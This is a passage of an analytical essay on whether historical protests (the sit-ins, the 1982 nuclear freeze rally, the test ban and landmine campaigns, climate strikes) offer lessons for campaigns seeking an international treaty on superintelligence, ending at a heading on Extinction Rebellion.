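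Andrews and Gaby give Lakey the strongest support. They found that Kennedy's officials changed course after concluding that the protests were widespread and would not stop. Biggs and Andrews support him less directly. They recorded only whether a city had a sit-in, so they can't compare the results of longer and shorter campaigns, and they did not study one-day marches. Wasow's vote estimates don't settle the question either, because a county near one protest counts the same as a county near fifty.

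Campaigns also failed often. Nearly two thirds of the cities with sit-ins had not desegregated by August 1960. Little Rock and Tallahassee held out against strong organisations and considerable protest, and Albany held out against King. Lakey cites many successful campaigns from the Global Nonviolent Action Database, which he founded, but a fair comparison would need a similar list of one-off protests.

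The March on Washington is a difficult case for Lakey's argument because it lasted one day and probably helped. Lakey could reply that it was part of a campaign, since it had a target and a bill to support. But if every useful march counts as part of a campaign, his claim becomes almost impossible to refute. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that a march achieves more when other people are already applying pressure and legislators have something specific to pass.

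Lakey allows an exception that may be the best argument for an AI march in Washington. In the late 1950s, Randolph and the strategist Bayard Rustin organised youth marches there to bring together black students who felt isolated on Southern campuses. Rustin did not expect the marches to influence the government. Lakey, who attended, recalls that these students went home and started the sit-ins. This is only one participant's recollection, but it suggests that people who attend a national march can start local action if they leave with a plan.

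### Conditions that may not recur

The sit-ins targeted store managers, who could desegregate a lunch counter in a day, and each desegregated counter was a gain even if the next city stayed segregated. The head of an AI company is in a similar position to the managers in Austin, who would desegregate only if their rivals did too. But no local committee could arrange a joint change among companies in rival countries, as one could among six stores in Nashville.

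Black shoppers also had economic power over the stores. Biggs and Andrews found that desegregation was more likely where black residents had higher incomes. They warn that disruption works less well when its targets do not depend on the protesters' community. A boycott by people who fear superintelligence would take few customers from AI companies unless it spread far beyond the present movement.

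Anyone who watched a waitress refuse to serve a student could see the injustice. The main danger that AI protesters warn about is still a prediction, so nobody can photograph it. A serious accident might change that, as PauseAI UK's scenario assumes, but organisers can't control whether or when one happens.

Connor's violence greatly helped the movement. In Albany, the police chief deliberately restrained his officers, and the campaign failed. Technology companies have little reason to attack protesters outside their offices, and the police in London or Washington will probably handle a peaceful march calmly. Wasow expects peaceful protests that meet no violence to get sympathetic coverage, but less of it. The March on Washington shows that a very large crowd can attract attention without violence.

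The movement could also draw on black churches, colleges and NAACP branches. Ministers led the Birmingham campaign, and the children gathered at the Sixteenth Street Baptist Church before they marched. Even with this base and seven years of local organising, the campaign struggled to find 30 people willing to go to jail until it turned to schoolchildren. AI groups have had much less time to build anything similar, and Irreplaceable does not plan to assemble its coalition of unions, parents and churches until 2027.

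## The nuclear freeze campaign and the Central Park rally of 12 June 1982

The nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s wanted two rival powers to agree to stop an arms race together, which is close to what many AI campaigners want now. Its New York rally on 12 June 1982 was the largest political demonstration the United States had seen. Irreplaceable cites the rally to recruit for its walkout, claiming that Washington and Moscow then "stepped back from the brink". The two governments never adopted a freeze. More than five years later they did agree to give up a whole class of missiles, but on different terms. The American government had begun to soften its language before the rally.

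### Building support, 1980 to 1982

Randall Forsberg, a young researcher on defence and disarmament, proposed a nuclear freeze to a meeting of peace groups in December 1979. Some of the groups were already asking the United States to stop making and deploying nuclear weapons unilaterally. Wittner recounts in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that Forsberg told them most Americans would agree with them if they asked both superpowers to stop. In her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", which four organisations published in April 1980, she proposed that both sides stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. She argued that the two arsenals were about equal, so a halt would leave neither side behind and reductions could follow.

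The campaign's plan for 1980 to 1984 was to win over peace groups, then larger interest groups, then the general public, and only then enter electoral politics. To look mainstream, the organisers put their headquarters in St. Louis rather than on the East Coast. Local activists moved faster than the plan. In November 1980 they got the freeze onto the ballot in 62 towns in western Massachusetts, and 59 approved it. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings also approved it. By mid-1982 the campaign was active in three quarters of congressional districts.

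Politicians had started to respond by then. In March 1982 Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, announced that they would introduce a freeze resolution. Robert McFarlane, later President Reagan's national security adviser, told Wittner that the administration then formed a group from the Defense Department, the State Department, the CIA and other agencies to campaign against the freeze. On 17 April, eight weeks before the Central Park rally, Reagan first said that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", a line better known from his 1984 State of the Union address. In the same radio address he told people protesting against nuclear war that he was with them. Members of his administration had talked earlier about fighting and winning such a war.

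Reagan had also made Moscow an offer. The Christian Science Monitor's *Senate committee kills nuclear-freeze proposal* (1982) reports that, just before the rally, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee rejected the freeze and endorsed his plan to cut American and Soviet warheads by a third.

### The rally and the ballots

The organisers timed the rally to coincide with a United Nations special session on disarmament. Marchers crossed Manhattan from the UN to Central Park, where Forsberg was among the speakers. The New York radio station WNYC (2015) puts the crowd at up to a million, while a photograph caption in the Arms Control Association's *Freeze! The Grassroots Movement to Halt the Arms Race* gives about 750,000.

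Less than two weeks later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 26 to 9 for a freeze resolution, with seven Republicans in favour, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *House panel, bucking Reagan, backs A-freeze*. This was the first time a congressional body had approved one over Reagan's opposition, and it is the best candidate for a quick effect of the rally. But Democrats controlled the House and Republicans controlled the Senate, so party control alone could explain why the two chambers' committees voted differently.

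The rally had little room to increase public support for the freeze. Six polls in 1982 and five in 1983 gave almost the same result, with the 1983 polls averaging 72 percent in favor and 20 percent against. Cortright (2024) reports in *Peace Movements and Policy* that support had been at least 70 percent since pollsters first asked.

The freeze votes were closer than the polls. On 2 November 1982, voters approved the freeze in eight of the nine states that had it on the ballot, and Wisconsin had already approved it in September. *Nuclear freeze referendum OK'd in eight states* (Jagoda, 1982) reports an average margin of about 60 to 40 in the places that passed it in November. California's measure, which Reagan had campaigned against, passed by only 52.3 to 47.7 percent, according to UC Law SF (1982), a law school archive. AI campaigners who rely on polls should expect a similar loss of support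 once opponents argue back.

More than 11 million people across the country voted for the freeze, over ten times as many as had come to Central Park. Wittner estimates that the ballots covered about a third of the American electorate. A member of Congress from Oregon or Michigan could look up how their district had voted, but had no way of knowing how many local voters a crowd in New York represented.

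Forsberg had hoped that a demand on both superpowers would be hard to attack as unpatriotic, but in November Reagan told reporters that "foreign agents" had helped to instigate the campaign. An FBI report released the following March, however, found no Soviet control of it.

### What Congress did with the freeze

Between the summer of 1982 and the spring of 1983, the House voted twice on the freeze and twice on money for the MX, a new missile that could carry ten nuclear warheads. A real freeze would have stopped the MX.

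| Date | Decision of the House | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 1982 | Replaces the freeze with support for Reagan's arms talks | 204 to 202 |
| 7 December 1982 | Removes $988 million for the MX | 245 to 176 |
| 4 May 1983 | Passes an amended freeze resolution | 278 to 149 |
| 24 May 1983 | Approves money for the MX | 239 to 186 |

Reagan telephoned members before the August vote, and in his diary that day he credited the calls with helping to win it (Reagan Foundation, 1982). The substitute that passed called for "substantial, verifiable, equitable" reductions instead of a halt (Voteview, *Key Vote 97th Congress > House > Vote 590*). If one member had switched sides, the vote would have tied and the substitute would have failed. The largest demonstration in American history therefore came within one vote of success in the House, although the Senate would almost certainly have stopped the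 resolution.

The House removed the MX money a month after the state ballots, as Voteview's *Key Vote 97th Congress > House > Vote 751* records. The ballots may have contributed, but the missile was also expensive, and ranchers, environmentalists and the Mormon church had fought an earlier plan to base it in Utah and Nevada.

When the freeze resolution came back to the House in 1983, members debated it for 42 hours over six days. Cortright notes that the text grew from 16 lines to 152. The campaign had asked for an immediate halt, but the final version called for negotiators to "decide when and how" to achieve one. According to Voteview's summary (*98th Congress > House > Vote 83*), it also allowed the United States to keep modernising and deploying weapons until both countries had ratified an agreement. Even under a freeze, each side could replace old weapons with new ones of the same type.

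NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* describes one more amendment, passed by 221 votes to 203, which would cancel any freeze that arms reductions did not follow within a specified time. Mackay reported in *The nuclear freeze resolution* that the negotiators would set the deadline. The resolution did not bind the president in any case. Leon Panetta, a Democrat, told the House that hawks and doves alike could "interpret anything you want in this resolution". Reagan welcomed the amendments in a statement published by the Reagan Library (1983) but refused to support the resolution, calling it ambiguous and internally inconsistent. The Senate later rejected a similar resolution.

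Twenty days after passing the freeze resolution, the same House approved funding for the MX missile (Voteview, *98th Congress > House > Vote 123*). The House has 435 members, so at least 82 must have voted for both the freeze and the missile.

### Decline and a narrower campaign

All the major candidates for the Democratic presidential nomination endorsed the freeze in 1984, and the party put it in its platform. Reagan beat the nominee, Walter Mondale, by a huge margin. By then he had adopted some of the movement's language, and he met the Soviet foreign minister shortly before the election. News coverage of the campaign had dropped sharply after 1983. The street movement faded, and in 1987 the campaign merged with SANE, an older disarmament group.

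Many activists moved into lobbying, where they had more success with a smaller demand. Peace groups, churches, taxpayers' associations and others fought dozens of congressional votes on the MX missile. They lost many, but by 1985 Congress had limited the programme to 50 missiles, a quarter of the 200 originally planned. Cortright, who took part in the movement, attributes much of this to groups that could get hundreds or thousands of voters in a legislator's district to write or call at short notice. The limit is a good example of a long campaign changing policy, though the missile's cost and the difficulty of finding somewhere to base it also helped.

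Even this success involved a bargain that the activists disliked. After the defeat of December 1982, several influential members of Congress offered to support the MX if Reagan negotiated more seriously. By late 1983 the administration had accepted a more flexible position in the arms talks. Opposition to the MX had become pressure for negotiations, but the missile received funding in exchange.

### The European missile protests

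In 1979 NATO decided to station new American cruise and Pershing II missiles in Western Europe, partly in response to Soviet SS-20 missiles. Protesters marched against the plan for years, and enormous crowds filled Western European cities in October 1983, just before the first missiles arrived. *Nuclear Freeze campaign*, an encyclopaedia article, estimates that five million people took part in antinuclear demonstrations that autumn. NATO deployed the missiles anyway. The Soviet delegation then walked out of the talks on medium-range missiles, so seventeen months after the Central Park rally the United States and the Soviet Union were further from an agreement than before it.

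In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated both NATO's new missiles and the SS-20s. Cortright recalls that members of the German Green Party, who had campaigned against the missiles, were glum about the treaty because they had failed to prevent the deployment. He told them to claim the treaty as their own, since they had rejected the missiles of both sides on their placards.

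The 1987 INF Treaty matched the European movement's goal of removing intermediate-range missiles, although the movement would count as a failure under NAVCO's one-year limit for success. But Reagan had formally proposed the same outcome, known as the zero option, in 1981. Officials may have chosen it partly to answer the protesters, who were already numerous. The match between the protesters' demands and the treaty still doesn't show that the protests produced it. A freeze would have left the Soviet SS-20s in place, whereas the treaty eliminated them.

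### Why the superpowers turned to arms control

Wittner gives most of the credit to public pressure. His best evidence is the memoir of Reagan's secretary of state, George Shultz. Shultz wrote that Reagan told him in the autumn of 1983 that if arms control remained a heated issue, he might go to the Soviet leader and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. This connects Reagan's thinking to the public argument unusually directly, but not to the Central Park rally in particular, because the rally had taken place more than a year earlier and many people were by then protesting in Western Europe.

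Wittner overstates the campaign's success when he says it had achieved its goals by the early 1990s. The arms race did largely stop, but the Soviet Union was collapsing, which would have changed the arms race even without the protests.

Jeffrey Knopf, a political scientist who worked for the freeze movement as a student, makes a more limited case in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2018). He argues that Reagan's government wanted to postpone talks until it had finished modernising its weapons, and that the freeze forced it to negotiate sooner. Once serious negotiations began, protesters had little influence over the terms, though they could matter again when the Senate had to ratify a treaty. In *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (1998), he also tested the idea statistically over the whole Cold War and found that protest was a significant source of American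 decisions to seek strategic arms talks.

A second explanation is that Reagan disliked nuclear weapons and would have tried to reduce them anyway. Knopf thinks the freeze movement may have helped bring out these views, so the two explanations may overlap. The timing gives the second explanation some support, because Reagan's most ambitious negotiations came in his second term, when he could not run again and the largest protests were over. Fear of losing an election explains his change of tone in 1984 much better than it explains the 1987 treaty.

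Gorbachev's arrival in March 1985 probably mattered more than either. Cortright, who is keen to credit the movement, concedes that negotiations were largely deadlocked until then. Wittner counters that the movement had influenced Gorbachev too. Gorbachev said that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of physicians, scientists and antiwar organisations, and he often met leaders of Western peace groups. He may have been flattering sympathetic foreigners, so his word is not conclusive. Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces*, traces such contacts from the Khrushchev years onward and argues that they affected Soviet policy. If he is right, the movement reached Moscow mainly through long relationships between experts. Similar contacts with Chinese scientists might do more for a treaty on AI than another march in Washington.

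Reagan's supporters credit military strength for the treaty. His policy assumed that Moscow would not accept equal reductions unless it faced an American build-up, and NATO's missiles in Europe gave him something to trade. On this view, the protesters nearly gave away the West's best bargaining chip, and the treaty was possible only because they failed to stop the deployment in 1983. This argument is hard to dismiss, since the treaty did trade away those missiles. But the Soviet Union first responded to the deployment by walking out of the talks, and it took four years to sign. The missiles may have been useful in the negotiations without being the reason Moscow wanted a treaty.

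The evidence best supports dividing the credit. Protest led the United States to make offers sooner and made a hostile tone politically damaging at home, but the agreement itself depended on a new Soviet leader. Irreplaceable's sentence omits everything that happened between the rally and the treaty.

### Protest and military spending

In *Useless Protest?* (2007), Marco Giugni looked for effects on policy over two decades rather than in a single episode. He counted protests by the American peace, environmental and anti-nuclear-power movements from 1975 to 1995, using the Sunday and Monday editions of *The New York Times*. For the peace movement, he measured policy by the yearly percentage change in defence's share of federal spending. He then checked whether that share fell or grew more slowly after years with more protest.

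| Relationship, with a delay of one year | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Peace protests and defence spending | +0.45 |
| Peace protests and politicians' statements for peace | +0.45 |
| Peace protests and the share of people who thought defence spending too high | +0.16 |
| Politicians' statements for peace and defence spending | +0.09 |
| The share of people who thought defence spending too high and defence spending | −0.33 |

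A coefficient of zero means no relationship, and one near 1 or −1 means a strong relationship. Only the two coefficients of 0.45 are statistically significant, and only at the lenient 10 percent level. After years with many protests, politicians talked more about peace, but defence spending also grew faster, which is the opposite of what the movement wanted. Reagan's military build-up probably provoked the protests and then continued.

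Giugni also tested whether protest worked when a movement had allies in Congress or public opinion on its side. That combination seemed to help the environmental movement, but he found no sign that it helped the peace movement. He suggests that governments are harder to move on national security than on domestic policy because other countries limit their choices and because they believe core interests are at stake. A treaty on AI would face both problems. Campaign contributions and the membership of peace organisations predicted policy no better than protest did, so the study does not support lobbying over marching.

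The study is too crude to support its title. It has about 20 yearly observations and no controls for other influences. Giugni argues that controls would only have weakened any effects, but if fear of the Soviet Union increased both protest and military spending, it could have hidden a real restraining effect of protest. His main tables also contain about 50 coefficients, of which around five would pass the 10 percent significance test by chance. Defence spending is also a poor measure of arms control, since most of the money pays for things other than nuclear weapons.

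Giugni counted events rather than people, which is the main difficulty in using his results to choose between one march and many. The Central Park rally had the same weight in his data as a small picket reported in the Sunday paper, so his results can't show whether a very large march has an effect that ordinary protests lack. They are also compatible with Knopf's, because a government can agree to talks and soften its language while it keeps buying weapons, as Reagan's did.

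### What the rally added

Before the rally on 12 June 1982, the campaign had majority support in the polls and a resolution in the Senate, and the government had set up a working group to defeat it. Reagan had changed his tone and offered arms cuts. The rally showed the whole country the movement's size in a single day, which hundreds of town meetings could not do. It may also have won a few votes in the House, which later split 204 to 202 on the freeze, but nobody has shown that it did.

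The rally did not start a series of larger marches. The Nation's *Remembering June 12* (2007) calls it the high-water mark of the protests, which then steadily declined. Activists returned to local work, and the November ballots came largely from local organising that had begun well before the rally. Meyer writes in *How to Save the World*, a study of movements against nuclear weapons, that "an event is not a social movement." The freeze movement had already been organising for two years, which helped to fill the park.

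### How a symbolic resolution can absorb a movement

Meyer argues that people mobilise over nuclear weapons when the authorities seem unable or unwilling to manage the danger. Officials can respond by opening talks, speaking more gently or voting for part of what the protesters want. Each response makes another march seem less urgent, even if the weapons programmes continue. In Meyer's account, therefore, a movement can shrink because it has had some influence, long before it gets what it asked for.

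The resolution of May 1983 worked in much this way. It let members of Congress tell worried voters they had supported the freeze and still vote for the MX missile three weeks later. The campaign's first strategy document had warned against entering national politics too early, but once members of Congress took up the freeze, the organisers felt they could not leave politicians to decide what the word meant. Cortright considers the freeze vote a net gain because it suggested that the government was coming round to the movement's position. But that impression was misleading, and people who believed it had less reason to keep protesting.

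A resolution urging Washington and Beijing to pursue limits on superintelligence could attract a large majority for the same reason, since hardly anyone would have to give anything up. Campaigners could guard against this by deciding in advance what a resolution must forbid to count as a victory, such as training runs above a stated size after a stated date. The freeze resolution would have failed this test, because the version the House passed on 4 May 1983 did not prohibit any weapon the United States was then building.

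## Campaigns that ended in treaties: the nuclear test ban and the landmine ban

Unlike the freeze campaign, the campaigns against nuclear testing and landmines both led to treaties that made governments stop doing something. Very large marches played little part in either campaign. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 bound the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain but allowed them to keep testing underground. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines completely, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it.

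### Fallout, milk and baby teeth

In March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific dropped radioactive ash on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Tests in the open air also spread smaller amounts of radioactive material, or fallout, around the world. Parents worried most about strontium-90, which the body treats much like calcium. It settled on grass, cows ate the grass, and children who drank the milk absorbed it into their bones and teeth. In 1958, scientists and volunteers in St. Louis began collecting baby teeth, eventually about 300,000, to measure the strontium-90 in them. Their early results, in 1961, showed that levels had been rising. Nobody could deny that fallout was in the milk, but experts disagreed about how many people it would make ill.

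In 1957 the chemist Linus Pauling started a petition for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests, and in January 1958 he took it to the United Nations, signed by more than 9,000 scientists. The Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) also began in 1957 and had about 130 local groups within a year. This pressure probably contributed to a pause in testing. President Eisenhower worried that the tests were damaging America's reputation abroad, and from late 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing while they negotiated. The Soviet Union ended the pause on 1 September 1961, and American protesters could not prevent it.

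Women Strike for Peace began as a one-day strike on 1 November 1961. Dagmar Wilson, a children's book illustrator, and a few friends in Washington called on women to leave their homes and jobs for the day. By the usual estimate, about 50,000 women took part in 60 cities. The organisers had planned nothing further, but the women kept in touch and carried on. In January 1962 they picketed the White House in the rain, and Kennedy told reporters that he had seen them and understood their message. That December, Wilson testified before a congressional committee that was looking for communists in the peace movement.

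The strike failed if judged by the government's next decision, because Kennedy resumed atmospheric testing in April 1962. Its lasting result was the organisation, which grew out of simultaneous events in many towns, as the Tea Party's local groups did.

### After the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and afterwards both leaders wanted a less dangerous relationship. A test ban would also make it harder for other countries to develop nuclear weapons. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was quarrelling with China, which was working on its own bomb. Both countries had just finished large series of tests, so they had less to lose by stopping than they would have had two years earlier.

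Norman Cousins, a magazine editor who had co-founded the campaign group SANE, carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev. He visited Khrushchev in April 1963 and urged Kennedy to make a new offer. On 10 June Kennedy announced talks in Moscow and promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. The negotiators finished the treaty in less than two weeks that July. Cousins then helped organise a citizens' committee to win over the Senate, which consented by 80 votes to 19, 14 more than the treaty needed.

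Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, credited Women Strike for Peace with helping to bring the treaty about. He saw the decision from the inside, but he had wanted a ban himself and may have overstated his allies' influence. Protest clearly wasn't enough without the change in the two leaders, since the same movement had failed to prevent the tests of 1961 and 1962. The campaign probably helped by keeping a test ban under discussion for six years. The treaty was nearly ready when the crisis made both leaders want some kind of agreement.

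### Why underground testing continued

A nuclear explosion in the air releases debris that other countries can detect from far away. But in the early 1960s, instruments could not reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the American government wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. By early 1963 it was asking for seven inspections a year, while the Soviet government, which regarded inspectors as spies, offered no more than three. The negotiators gave up on a complete ban and agreed to prohibit tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could monitor the other's tests without entering its territory.

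This compromise also suited people who wanted new weapons. American military chiefs supported the treaty on the understanding that vigorous underground testing would continue. A complete ban without their support might well have failed in the Senate.

The treaty dealt with most of the fallout, although France and China refused to sign and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980. It did much less to slow the arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union each carried out about two thirds of their nuclear tests after 1963, and the Americans opened a new part of their Nevada test site for larger underground explosions. With less fallout in the milk, families had less reason to protest, and Women Strike for Peace turned its attention to Vietnam. In 1974 the superpowers agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb, but that agreement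 did not take effect until 1990. A treaty banning all nuclear tests followed in 1996, but it is still not in force because nine more countries, including the United States, Russia and China, must ratify it.

### Six organisations and a group of willing governments

Mines keep killing people for decades after a war ends, and most of the victims are civilians. Jody Williams's *A Global Ban on Landmines* (1997), her speech at the treaty's signing, traces the campaign to people who cleared mines or fitted artificial limbs. They concluded that they would never catch up unless governments gave up the weapon. *International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, a profile on the Nobel Prize website, names the six organisations that formally started the campaign in October 1992: an American veterans' foundation, Human Rights Watch, Physicians for Human Rights, the aid groups Medico International and Handicap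 International, and the Mines Advisory Group, which clears mines.

Williams coordinated the campaign, which had no central office. Each member group chose the work that suited its own country, and regular meetings produced plans with specific tasks. By 1999 the campaign had more than 1,200 member organisations in 80 countries, according to *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines* (Williams, 1999). Some people marched, including Buddhist monks in Phnom Penh in April 1996, but Williams gives most of the credit to the groups' expertise in the field and their face-to-face meetings with diplomats.

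*The Evolving Arms Control Agenda* (Rutherford, 2000) explains how the campaign changed the way governments thought about mines. As late as 1994, every state accepted that they were legal. The campaigners publicised survivors' stories and alarming statistics, and presented mines as a humanitarian problem rather than a military one. Some of the statistics were rough. The Nobel Committee said there were probably more than 100 million mines in the ground, while the US State Department estimated 59 to 69 million. But the argument did not depend on the exact number. In March 1995, Belgium became the first country to ban mines by law.

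The usual place to negotiate a landmine ban was the UN convention on conventional weapons, where every state had to agree. Those talks ended in May 1996 with only modest new limits on mines. Campaigners had already begun meeting separately with governments that favoured a ban, and Canada offered to host the next meeting. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), 50 states and 24 observers attended the Ottawa meeting that October. At the end, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited them all back in fourteen months to sign a finished treaty. Williams recalls that even the governments that sincerely wanted a ban were horrified. But they had just signed a declaration in favour of one, so refusing was awkward.

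The final negotiations, held in Oslo in September 1997, did not require consensus. The United States wanted the treaty weakened to suit its own policies, and the other governments refused. According to Human Rights Watch (2011), 89 states adopted the text in Oslo and 122 signed it in Ottawa that December (Williams counts 121). Human Rights Watch attributes the increase largely to the Nobel Peace Prize, which went to the campaign and Williams in October and got campaigners meetings with ministers instead of junior diplomats. The prize may well have helped, but some governments may have been waiting to see the final text.

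The evidence that campaigners caused this treaty is stronger than the evidence for most of the protests in earlier sections, because hardly any government was considering a ban before campaigners asked for one. Rutherford accepts that strategic interests can explain which states signed, but argues that they cannot explain why a ban was on the agenda. He is a landmine survivor who took part in the campaign, and Williams and Human Rights Watch were at the centre of it, so all three had reasons to rate its influence highly. They also say the campaign had some luck. The Cold War had ended, and a Canadian diplomat told Rutherford that arms control negotiators had little else to do.

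### The treaty's effect on countries outside it

Global Rift, drawing on the campaign's annual *Landmine Monitor*, reports that 94 countries have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The number of countries with mined land fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. These gains did not require the great powers to join, because a mine that Belgium destroys can no longer injure anyone, even if Russia keeps its own.

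Bower's *Norms without the great powers* goes further, arguing that the treaty created a social standard that changed the behaviour of countries outside it, including the United States. The American record fits this fairly well. The United States stayed out, saying it still needed mines on the Korean peninsula, but Abramson's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) notes that it produced no new ones and used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. As recently as 2024, it followed most of the treaty's terms, according to CNA's *The work of the Mine Ban Treaty is unfinished* (2024). But some of this restraint predated the treaty, since Congress suspended mine exports in 1992, when the campaign was only starting.

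The restraint was also easy to reverse. In late 2024 President Biden's administration agreed to send mines to Ukraine. On 2 December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered a new policy that would let American commanders use mines anywhere in the world. A treaty member would have had to announce its withdrawal and wait six months before doing the same.

### The European withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

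Five members have now withdrawn from the Ottawa Convention, the treaty that bans landmines. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) records that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. The Baltic withdrawals took effect that December. Finland's took effect on 10 January 2026, according to its Foreign Ministry's *Finland’s withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect*, and Poland's on 20 February 2026, the date in the notice from the United Nations (2025). All five countries are close to Russia, which has used mines widely in Ukraine, and they said they needed mines for their own defence.

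At least 80,000 people signed a petition against leaving the landmine treaty, and more than 100 Nobel laureates expressed concern, but none of the five governments changed its mind. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce new mines. The day before Poland left, its prime minister said it would be able to mine its eastern border within 48 hours of a threat (Reuters, *Poland can mine border within 48 hours after Ottawa Convention exit*, 2026). Ukraine could not leave because the treaty does not allow a country to withdraw while at war. It announced a "suspension" instead, which the other members say the treaty does not allow either.

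ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that the treaty still has 162 members. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined recently, and Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed in. But the withdrawals show that some governments had given up mines partly because they did not expect to need them. Rutherford thought campaigners could do most against weapons of "dubious military utility". Mines on the Russian border no longer seemed to fit that description, and advanced AI never has. Governments already see AI as a source of military and economic power, and the more capable it becomes, the more tempting it would be to leave a treaty that limits it.

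### The 2017 ban on nuclear weapons

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons followed the landmine campaigners' method. It worked with willing governments, stressed the effects on victims and moved the negotiations to a forum where the nuclear powers had no veto. In July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and the campaign won the Nobel Peace Prize that year. The treaty came into force in 2021. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, nor has any country that relies on American nuclear weapons for protection.

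Supporters hope the treaty will gradually make nuclear weapons shameful, as the mine ban did for mines. This may take decades, so it is too early after nine years to call the attempt a failure. So far, though, there is little sign of this stigma. Yusupov (2026) reports in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* that the nuclear-armed states are still resisting commitments to disarm and are spending more on their arsenals.

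| Treaty | Members | Important countries outside | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | 126 | France, China | Underground tests |
| Mine Ban, 1997 | 162 | United States, Russia, China | Use and production by non-members |
| Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | More than 70 | All nine nuclear-armed states | Every existing nuclear arsenal |

### Which kind of treaty would limit AI

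A treaty on superintelligence without the United States and China would resemble the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons more than the mine ban. Each country that gives up mines makes some people safer, even if its neighbours keep theirs. But if a single company could build an AI that escaped human control, nearly everyone would be in danger, including people in the countries that had signed. The treaty might gain some time by reducing the number of competitors, but it would not remove the danger.

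The landmine campaign's methods might still be useful for getting an agreement onto the agenda. Krause (2014), in *Transnational civil society activism and international security politics*, compared campaigns on several weapons and concluded that campaigns need uncertainty about policy, a chance to reframe the issue, substantial resources and strategic partnerships. AI campaigners have plenty of policy uncertainty and some chance to reframe the issue. But they have no government willing to do what Canada did in 1996, when it set a date for a treaty and invited other countries to sign.

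The test ban is a better model than the landmine ban for binding the countries that matter. Three governments negotiated it and then opened it to everyone else, much as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would start with a coalition led by the United States and China. Inspection would be a bigger obstacle than it was in 1963. Talks on a complete test ban failed partly because the two sides could not agree on whether to allow three inspections a year or seven, whereas the institute's draft would give inspectors continuous access to large computing sites. Such access is conceivable, since the 1987 missile treaty let each superpower station inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for years.

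If the two governments could not agree on inspections, they might copy the compromise of 1963 and ban only what they could detect from outside, such as training runs in the largest data centres. Research on more efficient methods would continue, as underground testing did. If efficiency keeps improving about threefold a year, a model that needs ten times the permitted computation today would fit under the limit in about two years. A ban on releasing powerful models to the public would be even closer to the test ban, because it would remove the part of AI development that people see every day, and with it much of their reason to protest, while companies went on building stronger models for their own use.

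A treaty without the main developers could work better for AI than for nuclear weapons in one respect, because the chip supply chain contains monopolies. The most advanced AI chips depend on machines, parts or materials from the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. If those three governments agreed to restrict supplies, they could slow development in countries that had not signed. But all three rely on the United States for their defence, so they would be taking a much greater risk than Canada did when it defied Washington over landmines.

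## Climate strikes and civil disobedience, 2014 to 2025

Climate campaigners, like AI campaigners, need many governments to act together. Since 2014 they have tried one very large march, weekly school strikes, and road blockades by small groups. Governments adopted climate measures soon after several of the largest protests, but officials had usually started work on those measures before the protests. The school strikes took place often enough, and in enough towns, for researchers to test whether repeated protests in one place achieve more than a single protest.

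| Protest | Size | What governments did next | What was already under way |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's Climate March, New York, September 2014 | More than 300,000 people | The United States and China announced emissions targets in November | Talks between the two governments |
| Extinction Rebellion's blockades, London, April 2019 | Thousands of people and more than 1,000 arrests | A climate emergency motion in May and a net-zero law in June | Official work on a net-zero target |
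| School strike in Germany, 20 September 2019 | 1.4 million people, by the organisers' count | A climate package the same day and a climate law in December | A 2018 promise to pass a climate law |

### The People's Climate March and the deal with China

The People's Climate March took place two days before a United Nations climate summit in New York. Less than two months later, President Obama announced that the United States would cut its emissions by at least 26 percent from 2005 levels by 2025, and President Xi announced that China's would peak around 2030. Bill McKibben, one of the march's organisers, suggested on Twitter that the march had helped. This sequence is the closest climate precedent for what the planners of the Washington march on AI hope for.

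But the two governments had been negotiating in private since early that year, and in June Obama had proposed limits on emissions from power stations. In Good Authority's *Protests shape policy by shaping protesters* (2014), the political scientist Jennifer Hadden says the march may have contributed, but that this is very hard to show. She thinks the organising beforehand mattered most. Activists had spent several years presenting climate change as a matter of justice, which brought in trade unionists, religious leaders and people from the places most at risk. The crowd on the day came partly from that longer campaign.

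The deal also required much less of the two countries than an AI treaty would. Each chose its own target, and neither could punish the other for missing it. The Paris Agreement of 2015 worked the same way, and the United States has since left it twice, most recently in January 2026.

### Extinction Rebellion and Britain's net-zero law

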